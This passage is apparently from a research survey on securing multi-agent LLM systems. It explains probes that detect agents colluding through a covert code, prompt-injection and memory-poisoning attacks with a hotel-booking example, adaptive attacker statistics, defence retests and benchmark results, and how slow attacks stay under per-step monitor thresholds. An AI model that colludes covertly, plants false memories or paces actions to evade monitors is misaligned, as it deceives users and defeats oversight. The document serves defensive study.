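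In the most striking test, a game of blackjack, one agent counted cards and told a teammate when to raise its bets, using ordinary table talk as a code the two had invented before the game. The researchers had trained the probes on a very different kind of interaction. The best method still achieved an AUROC between 0.99 and 1.00 on each of four families of open models. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen colluding run gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen honest one, so chance gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1.

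Reading the conversation worked far worse. When told to look for suspicious behaviour, Claude Sonnet 5 marked every game as collusion, a false-alarm rate of 100%.

The false-alarm rate depends on the score above which the operator chooses to raise an alarm, which an AUROC does not specify, and a threshold that works for blackjack may be wrong for hotel bookings. The probes worked on other scenarios without retraining, but less reliably. The headline result is also somewhat optimistic because it uses the best method for each model family, and an operator would have to choose a method before knowing which one works best.

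The operator must have access to every agent's activations and trust that they are genuine. Developers have this access for their own models, and anyone who runs an open model has it too. The travel assistant's operator would not have it for a hotel agent run by an outside company, and a coalition is most likely to enter through an outside agent like this.

The blackjack players hid their code from people reading the conversation, but not from a probe. Work by Brito and Baquero suggests that internal signals may be less reliable against attackers who prepare for them. In their system, agents pass their model's working memory directly to a coordinator, and a filter rejects memory with unusually large values. The filter stopped crude tampering, but it missed an attacker with full access to the model who altered the memory while keeping the values at a normal size. Accuracy on 65 reasoning problems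 fell from 32% to 8%. This filter is much simpler than the Oxford probes and looks for tampering, not collusion, so its failure is only a reason for caution about the probes.

Brito and Baquero had more success with a cryptographic check that the memory had not changed on its way to the coordinator. It accepted all 774 honest transfers and rejected all 295 altered ones. But it cannot detect false memory that a compromised agent produces and signs correctly. It cannot detect collusion for the same reason, since colluding agents send authentic messages.

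### Limiting what agreement can release

Detection may not be necessary if agreement alone cannot release a dangerous action. On this view, the operator should limit the harm that five agents can do when all of them are wrong, instead of asking whether they can all be wrong. SecMAS makes the chosen answer more trustworthy, but it does not limit what the system may do with that answer, despite the reference to security by design in the paper's title.

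Some defences aim to prevent the confused deputy problem. Yang and colleagues group them under identity, policy and authority enforcement. One proposal, Agentic JWT, ties an agent's authorisation to the user's intent.

In the travel assistant, the payment tool could require an approval from the traveller that specifies the hotel, the maximum price and an expiry date. The tool would check each payment against this approval. If the traveller has approved €600, a payment of €900 fails whether one agent requests it or all of them do. The operator can still ask agents to check each other's work, but their agreement would be required in addition to the traveller's approval and could not replace it.

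Similarly, a fixed rule that no refund may exceed the recorded payment would have stopped the oversized refund in Xu and colleagues' example attack, provided the agents could not edit the payment records.

Such a check depends only on the requested action and the authority for it, so the agents' conversation does not affect the result. An attacker who knows the rule gains little unless they can forge an approval or alter the records. The rule sometimes blocks legitimate actions, such as booking a room that costs €5 more than the traveller approved. The operator can usually predict these false alarms from the rule, but a detector's mistakes are harder to predict.

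The case for limits on authority rests more on this reasoning than on experiments. Yang and colleagues regard two problems as open, namely how to preserve a user's intent while agents summarise and rephrase a request, and how to withdraw authority that has already spread. They also warn that central control makes a failure of the central component more damaging. A narrow tool permission can still allow a lot of harm, for example when an approved payment tool accepts any payee.

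A coalition can also do harm without breaking the limits. It can recommend the worst hotel under €600, or mislead the traveller into approving €900. If the traveller relies on the agents' summary, the coalition has influenced the approval too, so the approval screen should take the price and payee directly from the booking system.

The limits work well for payments, deletions and access to private data, where a program can check the action against a definite rule. They offer much less protection when the system gives advice. If a group of agents recommends a medical treatment or values a company, the harm comes from someone believing the answer, and the operator again needs some reason to think the agents reached it independently.

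## Attackers that adapt to feedback

Most tests of defences against colluding agents use attackers that follow fixed instructions. A defence that stops such an attack may only delay an adaptive attacker, which learns from each failure. How long the delay lasts depends on what the attacker learns, which signal it learns from and when it can use what it has learned.

The hotel owner who keeps rewriting his listing page learns which wording gets his hotel recommended. He judges each version by the day's bookings and can revise it the next day. If he also supplied the hotel agent, he could read the orchestrator's replies and revise within minutes.

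### Four attackers that are easily confused

Researchers apply the word "adaptive" to attackers with quite different abilities.

| Attacker | What it learns | Signal | When it learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimises a text, then fixes it | Which text works on a copy or approximation of the system | Results on the copy | Before the test |
| Makes repeated random attempts | Nothing that changes the next attempt | Success or failure | Never |
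| Designs an attack against a known defence | How the defence decides what to block | A published description or the code | Before the first attempt, and often between attempts too |
| Changes a compromised agent's template during operation | How the rest of the system is responding | Messages that reach the compromised agent | During the task |

A text that the attacker optimised beforehand, as in the conjunctive prompt attack, is fixed once the test begins. The same text can be adaptive in one test and fixed in another. Xu and colleagues developed the MAStrike attacks on Claude Opus 4.7, so the attacks were adaptive against that model but fixed against GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The results on the latter two models show how well the attacks transfer, but not how those models would fare against an attacker who had adapted to their responses.

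An attacker who makes repeated random attempts can succeed through repetition alone, because a language model may respond differently to the same text, but this attacker does not use the results of earlier attempts to improve later ones. A test's label does not always show whether its attacker adapts to feedback. For example, Anthropic calls the "Best-of-N" attacker in its browser tests adaptive, although "Best-of-N" usually means making N attempts and keeping the best.

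An attacker who knows the defence can prepare for it without feedback. In the SecMAS experiments, for example, some attackers knew that the system would select the most typical answer.

There is almost no direct evidence on templates that change during operation. Arif and colleagues leave them out, and the closest experiment, MAStrike, rewrites the compromised agents' instructions only between runs.

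A fixed template can still produce behaviour that adapts. GroupGuard's attackers kept the same prompts throughout a discussion, yet they responded to whatever the other agents wrote. With a changing template, the attacker could also replace the plan itself. If the orchestrator began to ask for a second price quote, the hotel agent's template could change to prepare for that check. An operator who inspected one version of the template would learn little about later ones. A tester would also have to save every version to repeat a run, which may be one reason experiments avoid changing templates.

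### What the attacker sees after each attempt

Adaptive attacks share a loop: the attacker makes an attempt, receives a signal and revises. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, describe human and automated attackers in much the same terms. What differs most between attackers is how much the signal reveals. In the travel assistant, the hotel owner might see any of the following:

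- The full trace, meaning every message and tool call. He can tell whether the hotel agent ignored his text, the orchestrator dropped it or the payment tool rejected the request.
- The final answer. He can tell whether the recommendation changed, but not which agent was responsible. If the attack succeeded without leaving a mark on the answer, he may not notice.
- A refusal. He learns that something in the system objected, and a refusal that gives a reason also tells him what to avoid.
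- Only whether the action occurred. A payment arrives or it doesn't, and all failures look alike.

Learning only whether an attack succeeded gives the attacker little information. As a rough measure, if an attempt succeeds 1% of the time, its result provides about 0.08 bits on average, compared with 1 bit for a fair coin toss. Nasr and colleagues found that this signal alone reduces an automated search to something like guessing, because the attacker cannot tell a near miss from a hopeless attempt. They therefore gave their automated attackers more detailed feedback, including a filter's confidence that a text was malicious.

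An operator can slow an attacker down by withholding such details, though this works better against outsiders than against a compromised agent inside the system. A compromised hotel agent receives the orchestrator's follow-up questions as part of its job, and a second compromised agent could report what happened at later steps.

### What repeated attempts add up to

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

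1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

For a 1% chance per attempt and 100 attempts, this gives 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

The result changes if targets differ. Suppose that half the targets have a 2% chance of failing on each attempt and the other half never fail. The average is still 1% per attempt, but the chance of success on a randomly chosen target is now

½ × (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰) + ½ × 0 ≈ 43%.

It can never exceed 50%, however long the attacker continues. A tester who made one attempt per target would measure about 1% in both cases and could not tell them apart.

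Attempts are not independent when the attacker learns from failures, because each failure can make later attempts more likely to succeed. If the chance of success is 1% for each of the first 50 attempts and 5% for each of the next 50, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰ × 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 95%, compared with 63% if it stayed at 1% per attempt.

Shared weaknesses reduce the chance of at least one success, because attempts that rely on the same weakness tend to succeed or fail together. The same applies across targets. If 20 companies run travel assistants and an attack has an independent 5% chance of working on each, it has a 64% chance of working on at least one. If all 20 assistants use the same model and the attack works on either all or none, that chance is only 5%, but a successful attack compromises all 20.

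Automated attackers seem especially prone to repeating themselves. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) describes a study by researchers at the University of Waterloo, Zhejiang University and KTH. They ran two attack programs against a small model, Qwen3-4B, and retrained it separately on the working attacks each program found, 7,132 from one and 4,282 from the other. The model retrained on the larger collection did worse against three unfamiliar attacks. At worst, 19 of its 40 tasks were hijacked, compared with 11 for the other model.

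The researchers attribute this at least partly to programs that find one trick and keep rewording it. The original model had already failed all 40 tasks, so the percentages are high by design, but the same pattern appeared in three of four set-ups. The number of successful attacks is therefore a poor measure of how broad a test was.

Repeated attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 also succeeded less often than independent attempts would have. In a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan, a single strong attack succeeded 4.7% of the time, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. The success rate was 33.6% with ten attempts and 63% with 100, whereas independent attempts at 4.7% each would have given about 38% and 99%.

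A simple model comes close to all three figures. If each attempt has a 7.5% chance of succeeding on 63% of the test cases and no chance on the other 37%, the expected rates are 4.7%, 34% and 63%. The model was fitted to the first and last figures, so only the middle one tests it, and other mixtures of easy and hard cases would also fit. The cases where every attempt failed were tested only against the attacks in this benchmark, and a new kind of attack might succeed on some of them.

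The same caution applies to a long run of failed attacks. Willison (2026) discusses a public challenge in which 6,000 attempts failed against an agent running on Claude Opus 4.6. If the attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed, this would rule out a success rate above about 0.05% with 95% confidence. The result would be much weaker evidence about a new trick if most attempts were variations on a few familiar ones. Willison sees the result as real progress, but still advises against relying on such a system where a prompt injection could do irreversible damage.

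### Twelve defences retested

Nasr and colleagues measured how far a defence's reported strength depends on a fixed attacker. The researchers, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organisations, retested 12 defences in October 2025. Some of the defences target prompt injection and others target jailbreaks, in which users themselves try to get forbidden content from a model. They work in four ways:

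- Three add or repeat instructions in the prompt (Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching and RPO).
- Three train the model on examples of attacks (Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign).
- Four use a separate filter to screen text (Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Model Armor).
- Two rely on a check that the attacker supposedly does not know about (Data Sentinel and MELON).

For each defence, the researchers chose one of four types of attacker. The first used the model's gradients, which show how small changes in the input affect the output. The second was a language model trained by reinforcement learning, and the third was an automated search guided by a language model. The fourth was a group of more than 500 people competing for $20,000 in prizes.

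The adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12 defenses, while most of the original papers had reported rates near zero. For example, the attack success rate against MetaSecAlign rose from 2% to 96%. StruQ failed in every case tested.

Comparisons with the original papers can confuse the effect of the attacker with the effects of different models and tasks. On AgentDojo, a test environment of everyday agent tasks, the researchers ran a standard fixed attack and the automated search against the same models and defences, which makes the attacker's effect easier to isolate. The search could make up to 800 queries for each of 80 cases.

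| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed | Gemini 2.5 Pro, adaptive | GPT-5 Mini, fixed | GPT-5 Mini, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

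The fixed attack never worked on GPT-5 Mini, even without a defence, so a 0% attack success rate with any of these defences added would not show whether the defence works.

Nasr and colleagues conclude that prompting defences make a model no more robust, but under adaptive attack Spotlighting lowered the attack success rate on GPT-5 Mini from 75% to 47%. With 80 cases, that difference is too large for sampling error alone. It could still reflect luck in the search, which varied considerably from run to run and was run only once per case. PIGuard lowered the rate on both models, but it also reduced the share of legitimate tasks that Gemini completed from 74% to 39%.

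The median number of queries needed to find a working attack was between 13 and 110, depending on the model and the defence, but this counts only successful searches. For GPT-5 Mini with Spotlighting, the reported median is 73.5 queries, but the search failed in 53% of cases, so the median over all cases would be more than 800.

People did better than the search in the 29 scenarios that both attempted. At least one participant succeeded in every scenario, while the search succeeded in 69%. The comparison favours the participants, since hundreds of people tried and the search had a single run. Among individuals who attempted all 29, the best succeeded in 75%, but two others scored below the search.

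In the human competition, the success rate per submission was a poor measure of a defence's strength. On one task with Gemini 2.5 Flash, 9.3% of submissions succeeded without a defence and 23.8% succeeded with PromptGuard. The filter is unlikely to have helped attackers this much. The rates also depend on who chose to attack each version, how many weak attempts they submitted, and whether they kept submitting variations of an attack that had already worked.

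All 12 defences that Nasr and colleagues tested failed to some degree, but the study left out defences that fix the plan before the agent reads any untrusted content. Nasr and colleagues excluded these because the attack could not succeed in most of the selected scenarios, and they add that such defences suit only some tasks. The omission matters for multi-agent systems because this approach is the most like the limits on authority that could protect the travel assistant's payments. The study also did not test a system of several agents, and its models are now old.

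### Competitions and system cards in 2026

Public competitions show what human attackers can do against single agents. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a competition that Gray Swan ran with government institutes and major developers, in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. To succeed, an attack had to make the agent take a harmful action and, in nearly all scenarios, keep the agent's final reply from revealing it.

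Success rates per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. But participants succeeded at least once against Claude Opus 4.5 in 13 of 37 scenarios (35%), and against Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37.

The overall success rate also depends on whether the unit is an attempt or a submission. Participants could see the agent's response before deciding whether to submit an attack for judging. They submitted 67,634 of their attempts, and 8,648 succeeded, which is 3.2% of attempts but 12.8% of submissions. The 3.2% may be slightly too low, since nobody judged the attempts that participants chose not to submit.

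Successful attacks on each model rose roughly in line with the number of attempts. This trend doesn't settle whether participants learned, because the count includes repeated successes in the same scenario, and newcomers may have offset the progress of experienced attackers. Successes against Kimi K2 and DeepSeek V3.1 rose faster per attempt when participants found templates that worked widely. One family of nearly identical texts, all from the same person, worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models.

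Attackers can also develop attacks on one model and use them against another. Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 successful attacks on all the models. The 44 that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 44–81% of the time on the others, while attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, never worked on Claude Opus 4.5. Limiting attempts against one system therefore does not stop an attacker from refining attacks on other systems.

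Some developers now publish results by number of attempts in system cards, the reports that accompany a new model. The table shows figures from Anthropic's cards for three Claude models, alongside the rate expected if attempts were independent. VentureBeat reported the figures for Opus 4.6, and *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) reported those for Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

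| Model and test | One attempt | Several attempts | Expected if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, computer use, no added safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% (200 attempts) | Almost 100% |
| Opus 4.8, Gray Swan benchmark | 0.5% | 5.5% (15 attempts) | 7% |
| Opus 5, Gray Swan benchmark | 0.2% | 2.0% (15 attempts) | 3% |

The measured rate is below the rate predicted for independent attempts in every row, although rounding could explain part of the gap for Opus 5. Evidently, some cases are much harder than others, or the attempts are too similar to count as separate chances. Learning may still have helped the attackers, but not enough to close the gap.

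The success of an attack depends as much on the setting as on the model. In a restricted coding environment, Opus 4.6 withstood all 200 attempts. In computer use, where the agent operates a graphical interface, safeguards reduced the attack success rate at 200 attempts only to 57.1%. For Opus 5 as a browser agent, The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports no successful attacks in 129 scenarios. Even if those scenarios were a random sample of what an agent might encounter, that result would be consistent with a true success rate of up to about 2.3%.

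OpenAI used self-play to train GPT-Red, an automated attacker. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that the company's latest models had already saturated the usual robustness tests. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, GPT-Red's direct attacks succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol about 0.05% of the time, and its indirect attacks 3.77%. These per-attempt rates cannot be compared with the 20.0% that Schneier quotes for the same model within 15 attempts on Gray Swan's benchmark, because the attacks and tasks differ. OpenAI also uses GPT-Red to make its models more robust, so a model may do better against GPT-Red than against an unfamiliar attacker.

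Developers still vary in how much they disclose about prompt injection. VentureBeat compared safety documents from the first half of 2026 and found that Anthropic's card for Opus 4.8 gave separate results for different numbers of attack attempts, while OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 gave a single score on known attacks. Google had published no prompt injection benchmark for Gemini 3.

Independent testing fills some of this gap. In Gray Swan's new tracker, 15 attacks compromised Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time and Nvidia's open model Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3% of the time (iAfrica, *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*). The rate for Kimi K3.1 Pro, another open model, was 64.7% (Fakti.bg, *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*). The best models have clearly become more resistant, but an operator cannot assume that the model a supplier has chosen for the hotel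 agent is one of them.

There is much less evidence from multi-agent systems. MAStrike's revisions after failures probably explain little of its success. Xu and colleagues also tested AiTM, an earlier method that revises its attack by reflecting on the results, and it failed in every category on all three models. This result may understate AiTM's effectiveness because Xu and colleagues adapted it to their own systems, but it does show that feedback is of little use to an attacker who controls the wrong agents or cannot find a promising direction. Measuring the success rate by number of attempts, with the same agents compromised throughout, would show how much the feedback itself contributes.

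### Whether these attackers are too strong

Developers can reasonably object that such tests give attackers advantages they would rarely have in practice. In Dziemian and colleagues' competition, participants saw the whole conversation before writing their attack and knew exactly which action they had to trigger. The hotel owner would not see the traveller's conversation or the assistant's tool calls. Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers hundreds of queries per case, and some attackers received scores from inside the defence. A real service could notice hundreds of failed attacks and close the account.

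Nasr and colleagues reply with Auguste Kerckhoffs's 1883 principle for military ciphers, that a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows how it works. Only the cipher's key has to be secret, and its owner can quickly replace a stolen one. If a defence depends on a secret design, a leak or a lucky guess can defeat it everywhere it is used, and the operator may have no replacement.

The MELON results show that keeping a defence secret can add little protection. MELON runs an agent a second time with a neutral request in place of the user's. If the agent makes the same tool calls again, MELON attributes them to something in the data. On Llama 3.3 70B, the search succeeded in 76% of cases when the attacker did not know that the defence existed and in 95% when the attacker had its full design. Participants in the human competition also did not know which defences they faced.

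Nasr and colleagues assume that attackers have ample computing power because they want to know whether a defence works at all, not how much effort it takes to break. They argue that a defence that can be broken in a day on ordinary hardware is not comparable to a cipher that no existing computer could break. That standard is right for claims of robustness, but an operator also has to decide how much to spend on protection, and an attack that takes 800 visible attempts is less threatening than one that takes 13.

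An attacker may be able to practise out of sight. The hotel owner could open his own account with the travel assistant and test listings there, or run an open model at home. The transfer results suggest that such practice would often help, and the MAStrike attacks often worked on GPT-5.5 without any feedback from it. Limits on live attempts help most when an attacker cannot obtain a good substitute for the target, for instance because the system depends on private tools and records.

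Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are within a single turn. That is true only with respect to access, since a few hundred people working for a few weeks cannot try everything an attacker could, and a more skilled or better funded group might do better with the same information. The competition has since become a recurring event. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) also describes a three-week public bounty, again run by Gray Swan, that targets agents in the software where customers use them. Such tests should give a better idea of what attackers can achieve with realistic access.

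### What a result has to disclose

An attack success rate against an adaptive attacker means little without the attacker's access, its budget and the rule for stopping.

An attacker's access covers what it knew at the start and what it saw after each attempt. Any earlier practice on another system also counts as access. "Black-box" is too vague a description of access, because it could mean that the attacker saw the full final answer or only whether a payment went through. In a multi-agent system, the description also has to state which agents' messages the attacker could read.

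The budget should include the attempts per target, the total across all targets, and the computation, money or working time used. The number of attempts alone can mislead, because 50 attempts by an expert who studies each failure are not equivalent to 50 automated rewordings. If the attacker has already practised elsewhere, a small budget can also look more effective than it was.

The rule for when an attacker stops can change the reported success rate more than any defence in the experiments. In a hypothetical test with ten targets and up to 100 attempts on each, the attacker breaks five targets on the tenth attempt and never breaks the other five, whichever stopping rule it follows. If it stops at the first success on each target, it has five successes in 550 attempts, a rate of 0.9%. If it uses all its attempts and repeats each winning text, which then works half the time, it has 230 successes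 in 1,000 attempts, or 23%.

In Anthropic's browser tests, the attacker had 100 attempts per environment. The 1.4% reported for Opus 4.5 with improved safeguards is the share of attacks that succeeded, not the share of environments breached. It could mean that the attacker broke into nearly every environment once or into a few of them many times. An operator would respond very differently to these two cases.

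The check that confirms an attack succeeded needs to be separate from the signal that guides the attacker. In one of Nasr and colleagues' experiments, the automated attacker learned to raise its score in a way that revealed nothing about the defence, so the researchers checked successful attacks by hand. A report should therefore state who or what confirmed each success, and whether the attacker could learn from that check.

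For the travel assistant, an adequate statement might read: "The attacker controlled one listing page, knew the design of the defence and saw only the final recommendation. After 2,000 practice attempts on a copy, it had up to 100 attempts on each of 50 bookings, and stopped work on a booking once the booking records confirmed a payment. It succeeded on six bookings, after a median of 40 attempts, and failed in all 100 attempts on each of the other 44."

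## Attacks spread over a long interaction

In a long-horizon attack, the target system carries something forward from earlier steps, such as a stored note or a permission, and the harm depends on it. An adaptive attack doesn't require this, because the attacker can learn from each failure even if the system starts every attempt with no memory of earlier ones.

A long-horizon attack depends on the combined effect of several steps, however long they take. Twenty tool calls in half a minute can be a long-horizon attack if the last one does harm only because of what the first nineteen left behind. If the travel assistant leaves an email unread for three weeks, then opens it and immediately obeys an injected instruction, that is an attack on a single request, despite the delay.

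### Dependence between steps

Count as one step a single outside input, such as a request or a web page, together with everything the agents do in response before the next input. Let xₜ be the input at the step where the harm occurs, and hₜ everything the system carries into that step: the conversation so far, stored notes, files and permissions. Let h°ₜ be what it would have carried if the attacker had done nothing earlier. The attack is long-horizon if

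P(harm | xₜ, hₜ) > P(harm | xₜ, h°ₜ).

If a false payment note enters a traveller's profile in January and a payment for a March booking goes to the wrong place, a tester could repeat the booking without the note in the profile. If the payment then goes to the right place, the harm depended on the January note.

Repeated attempts do not meet this condition. An attacker who makes 100 independent attempts may need weeks to succeed, but the attempt that works would also have worked on a fresh system. A text that an attacker has improved through feedback would also work on a fresh system, because only the attacker retains what was learned. Most of the attacks in the experiments below are both adaptive and long-horizon.

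The system can carry an attack forward in at least four forms.

| Form | What carries over | Example in the travel assistant | What a check on one step finds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual steering | A goal or judgement that has moved slightly | Over many pages, "the cheapest hotel" becomes "a hotel of a certain brand" | A small, defensible preference |
| Harmful task in innocuous parts | The results of earlier parts | One request finds a passport scan, the next looks up an address, and a third emails the scan there | An ordinary search, lookup or email |
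| Stored content that acts later | A note, file or summary | A false payment preference from January diverts a payment in March | A routine note, then a routine lookup |
| Access kept for repeated use | A permission, login or scheduled task | A stranger's address stays on the list of people who receive itineraries | An authorised delivery |

A split task fails if any part fails. With five parts that each succeed independently 90% of the time, the whole succeeds 0.9⁵ ≈ 59% of the time. Gradual steering is more robust, since losing one nudge out of 20 changes little. Stored content has to get in only once and can take effect later. Kept access lets an attacker do harm again after the operator has dealt with the first case, because recalling one itinerary does not stop the next from going out.

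### One false instruction from entry to action

The stored payment note shows how little the attacker has to do after the beginning.

1. **Entry.** In January the traveller asks for a hotel in Lisbon. The hotel agent reads a listing to which the owner has added a false statement about how this traveller prefers to pay.
2. **Storage.** After the booking, the hotel agent writes a summary of the trip for the traveller's profile. The summary includes the statement as a preference and omits where it came from.
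3. **Retrieval.** In March the traveller asks for a hotel in Porto. The account agent searches the profile for anything about payment and finds the note.
4. **Action.** The account agent pays the account that the note specifies and reports that it followed the traveller's preference.

The second stage does the most damage because it changes the statement's apparent author. In January the statement was part of a web page, which a filter might treat as untrusted, but by March it is an entry in the traveller's own profile. Yang and colleagues describe this as a general problem in which each exchange can be valid on its own, but a summary or stored update drops the origin or purpose that a later decision needs.

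The stages also determine how likely the harm is. Let s be the chance that the note gets into the profile, r the chance that a given later booking retrieves it, and a the chance that the account agent then acts on it. If later bookings are independent, the chance of harm within n of them is

P(harm) = s × [1 − (1 − r·a)ⁿ].

With s = 30%, r = 20% and a = 50%, the first later booking goes wrong in 3% of cases. At least one of the first ten later bookings goes wrong in about 20% of cases. However many bookings follow, this share cannot exceed 30%, because the note was stored in only 30% of cases.

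### Long-horizon attacks in AgentLAB

*AgentLAB* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests the first three forms of attack on single agents. The benchmark has 644 cases in 28 simulated environments, such as an office workspace and a web shop. In each case, one language model plans the attack, another writes the text and revises it after reading the agent's responses, and a third judges whether the attack has succeeded.

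Intent hijacking and objective drifting both steer the agent gradually, the first through a malicious user and the second through content the agent reads. Tool chaining and task injection are split-task attacks that differ in the same way, with tool chaining coming from the user and task injection from the content. In memory poisoning, the attacker plants content that the agent stores and uses later. The table gives the ASR per case for the three newest models in the test, all of which now have successors.

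| Attack | Attacker's position | Turns allowed | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 3 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intent hijacking | User | 7 | 59.8% | 46.2% | 27.2% |
| Objective drifting | Outside content | 15 | 73.7% | 15.8% | 5.3% |
| Tool chaining | User | 20 | 94.6% | 95.9% | 73.3% |
| Task injection | Outside content | 5 | 21.5% | 43.1% | 0% |
| Memory poisoning | Outside content | 12 | 51.3% | 67.3% | 38.8% |

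The published overall rate for GPT-5.1, 69.9%, averages only four of the attacks. With task injection included, the average falls to 60.2%.

Tool chaining worked best on all three models, which Jiang and colleagues attribute to each tool call looking harmless. Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually resisted a user who tried to talk it into a harmful task, but the same safeguards had little to detect in a chain of such calls.

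To measure the effect of the extra length, they compared task injection with a well-known fixed text that demands the whole harmful action at once. The ASR rose from 2.1% with the fixed text to 21.5% with task injection on GPT-5.1, from 50.7% to 86.8% on Llama 3.1, and from 41.0% to 43.1% on Gemini 3 Flash. Neither attack ever succeeded on Claude Sonnet 4.5. These percentages all fit a set of 144 cases, which would make the increase 28 cases for GPT-5.1 and only three for Gemini.

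The longer attack was tailored to the task and revised along the way, while the single-step text was generic and fixed, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of length. A fairer control would deliver an equally tailored and revised text in a single step.

Jiang and colleagues varied the number of turns and the number of revision rounds separately, and found that adding turns raised the attack success rate more steeply. On GPT-4o, the success rate of task injection rose from 0% with no turns to about 80% with five. This does not isolate the effect of earlier turns on later ones, because each extra turn also gives the attacker another chance to succeed. Clearing the agent's history before the final turn would show how much the earlier turns had contributed.

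### Poisoned memory

In the memory-poisoning cases, the agent first reads routine material, such as emails, code and product pages, in which the attacker has hidden false claims about the user's habits. The agent's memory software stores some of these claims as preferences. Later the agent receives a request that calls for caution, and the memories it retrieves make the careless response look like normal practice. In one example, an agent publishes a file line by line, including a social security number, because its memory suggests that the user often automates uploads.

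Memory poisoning succeeded in 35–67% of cases across six models. It succeeded in 38.8% of cases against Claude Sonnet 4.5, although task injection never worked on that model. Operators therefore cannot assume that an agent that does well on injection tests will handle its own memory safely. Llama 3.1, by contrast, had the lowest rate for memory poisoning and one of the highest for task injection, possibly because it made less use of its stored memory.

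The size of the effect is uncertain because the main results don't include a rate for the same requests with a clean memory. Jiang and colleagues checked beforehand that GPT-5.1, acting as a monitor, refused the benchmark's harmful tasks, but this doesn't show that Gemini 3 Flash would have refused them without the false memories.

They conclude that defences against one-step attacks transfer poorly to long ones, but their results are more mixed. A classifier that screens tool outputs cut the success rate of task injection on GPT-4o from 79.9% to 12.7%, and of objective drifting on GPT-5.1 from 73.7% to 7.8%. It did much less against memory poisoning, where the rate fell from 51.3% to 38.5% on GPT-5.1 and from 38.8% to 32.7% on Claude Sonnet 4.5. This may be because a false preference does not read like an instruction. Simply repeating the user's request at every round worked better on Claude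 Sonnet 4.5, where the success rate fell to 8.1%, but barely helped GPT-4o.

### Why step-by-step checks miss slow change

Suppose a monitor scores each step for how far the travel assistant has departed from the traveller's wishes. In honest runs, scores average 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and the monitor raises an alarm for any score above 3. A slow attack raises the average to 0.5.

If the scores follow a normal distribution, an honest step triggers the alarm 0.13% of the time and a step under attack 0.62% of the time. Most attacked steps therefore look like honest ones. The difference becomes visible when the monitor adds the scores up. After n independent steps the attack has shifted the total by 0.5n, while the standard deviation of the total has grown only to √n. Measured in standard deviations, the shift is

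0.5n ÷ √n = 0.5√n,

which reaches 3 when n = 36.

At that point the average total has only just reached the threshold, so the chance of an alarm is 50%. It rises quickly afterwards.

| Steps | At least one single-step alarm, honest run | At least one single-step alarm, under attack | Alarm from the total, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36 | 5% | 20% | 50% |
| 64 | 8% | 33% | 84% |
| 100 | 13% | 46% | 98% |

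A monitor that checks the total only once, at the end, gives a false alarm in only 0.13% of honest runs, so the total is better in both respects if the attack lasts long enough. An attacker who needs only 20 steps to change the assistant's preference can stop before the total becomes informative.

The calculation also depends heavily on the steps being independent. A hurried traveller, for example, may make every step of a trip look slightly unusual. If each pair of steps has a correlation of just 0.1, the shift after 36 steps is 1.4 standard deviations instead of 3, and it never passes 1.6 however long the run is. The monitor must also know roughly when to start counting. If 64 honest steps come before the 36 attacked ones, the shift in the total is 18 ÷ √100 = 1.8 standard deviations. A monitor could count only recent steps, but it would then discard early evidence of a slow attack.

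Tightening the single-step alarm is expensive. If each step has a 1% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one in a 500-step run is

1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 99%.

To keep false alarms to 5% of 500-step runs, the operator would have to set a threshold that gives only about one false alarm per 10,000 steps. At that threshold, the single-step check would catch the half-deviation attack in about 28% of runs.

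### A separate security record

Real agents produce no single number that a monitor can add up. In *Safeguarding LLM Agents against Long-Horizon Threats via Shadow Memory*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) use a written record instead of a total. Their system, ShadowMem, keeps short notes on anything in the run that matters for security, separate from the agent's own memory. The idea comes from the shadow stack, a protected copy of the addresses a program should return to, which a computer uses to detect tampering with the originals.

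The attacker in their threat model is either a malicious user or someone who controls content that the agent reads. The attacker can watch the agent's whole trajectory, meaning every instruction, tool call and result, and adapt to it, but cannot see the model's parameters or the defence.

Let sₜ₋₁ be the latest completed step, mₜ the record and aₜ the tool call that the agent wants to make. Before each call, ShadowMem does two things:

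- mₜ = M(mₜ₋₁, sₜ₋₁). A memory manager M updates the record from the previous version and the latest step.
- decision = J(aₜ, mₜ). A judge J reads the record and either approves the call or blocks it and gives a reason.

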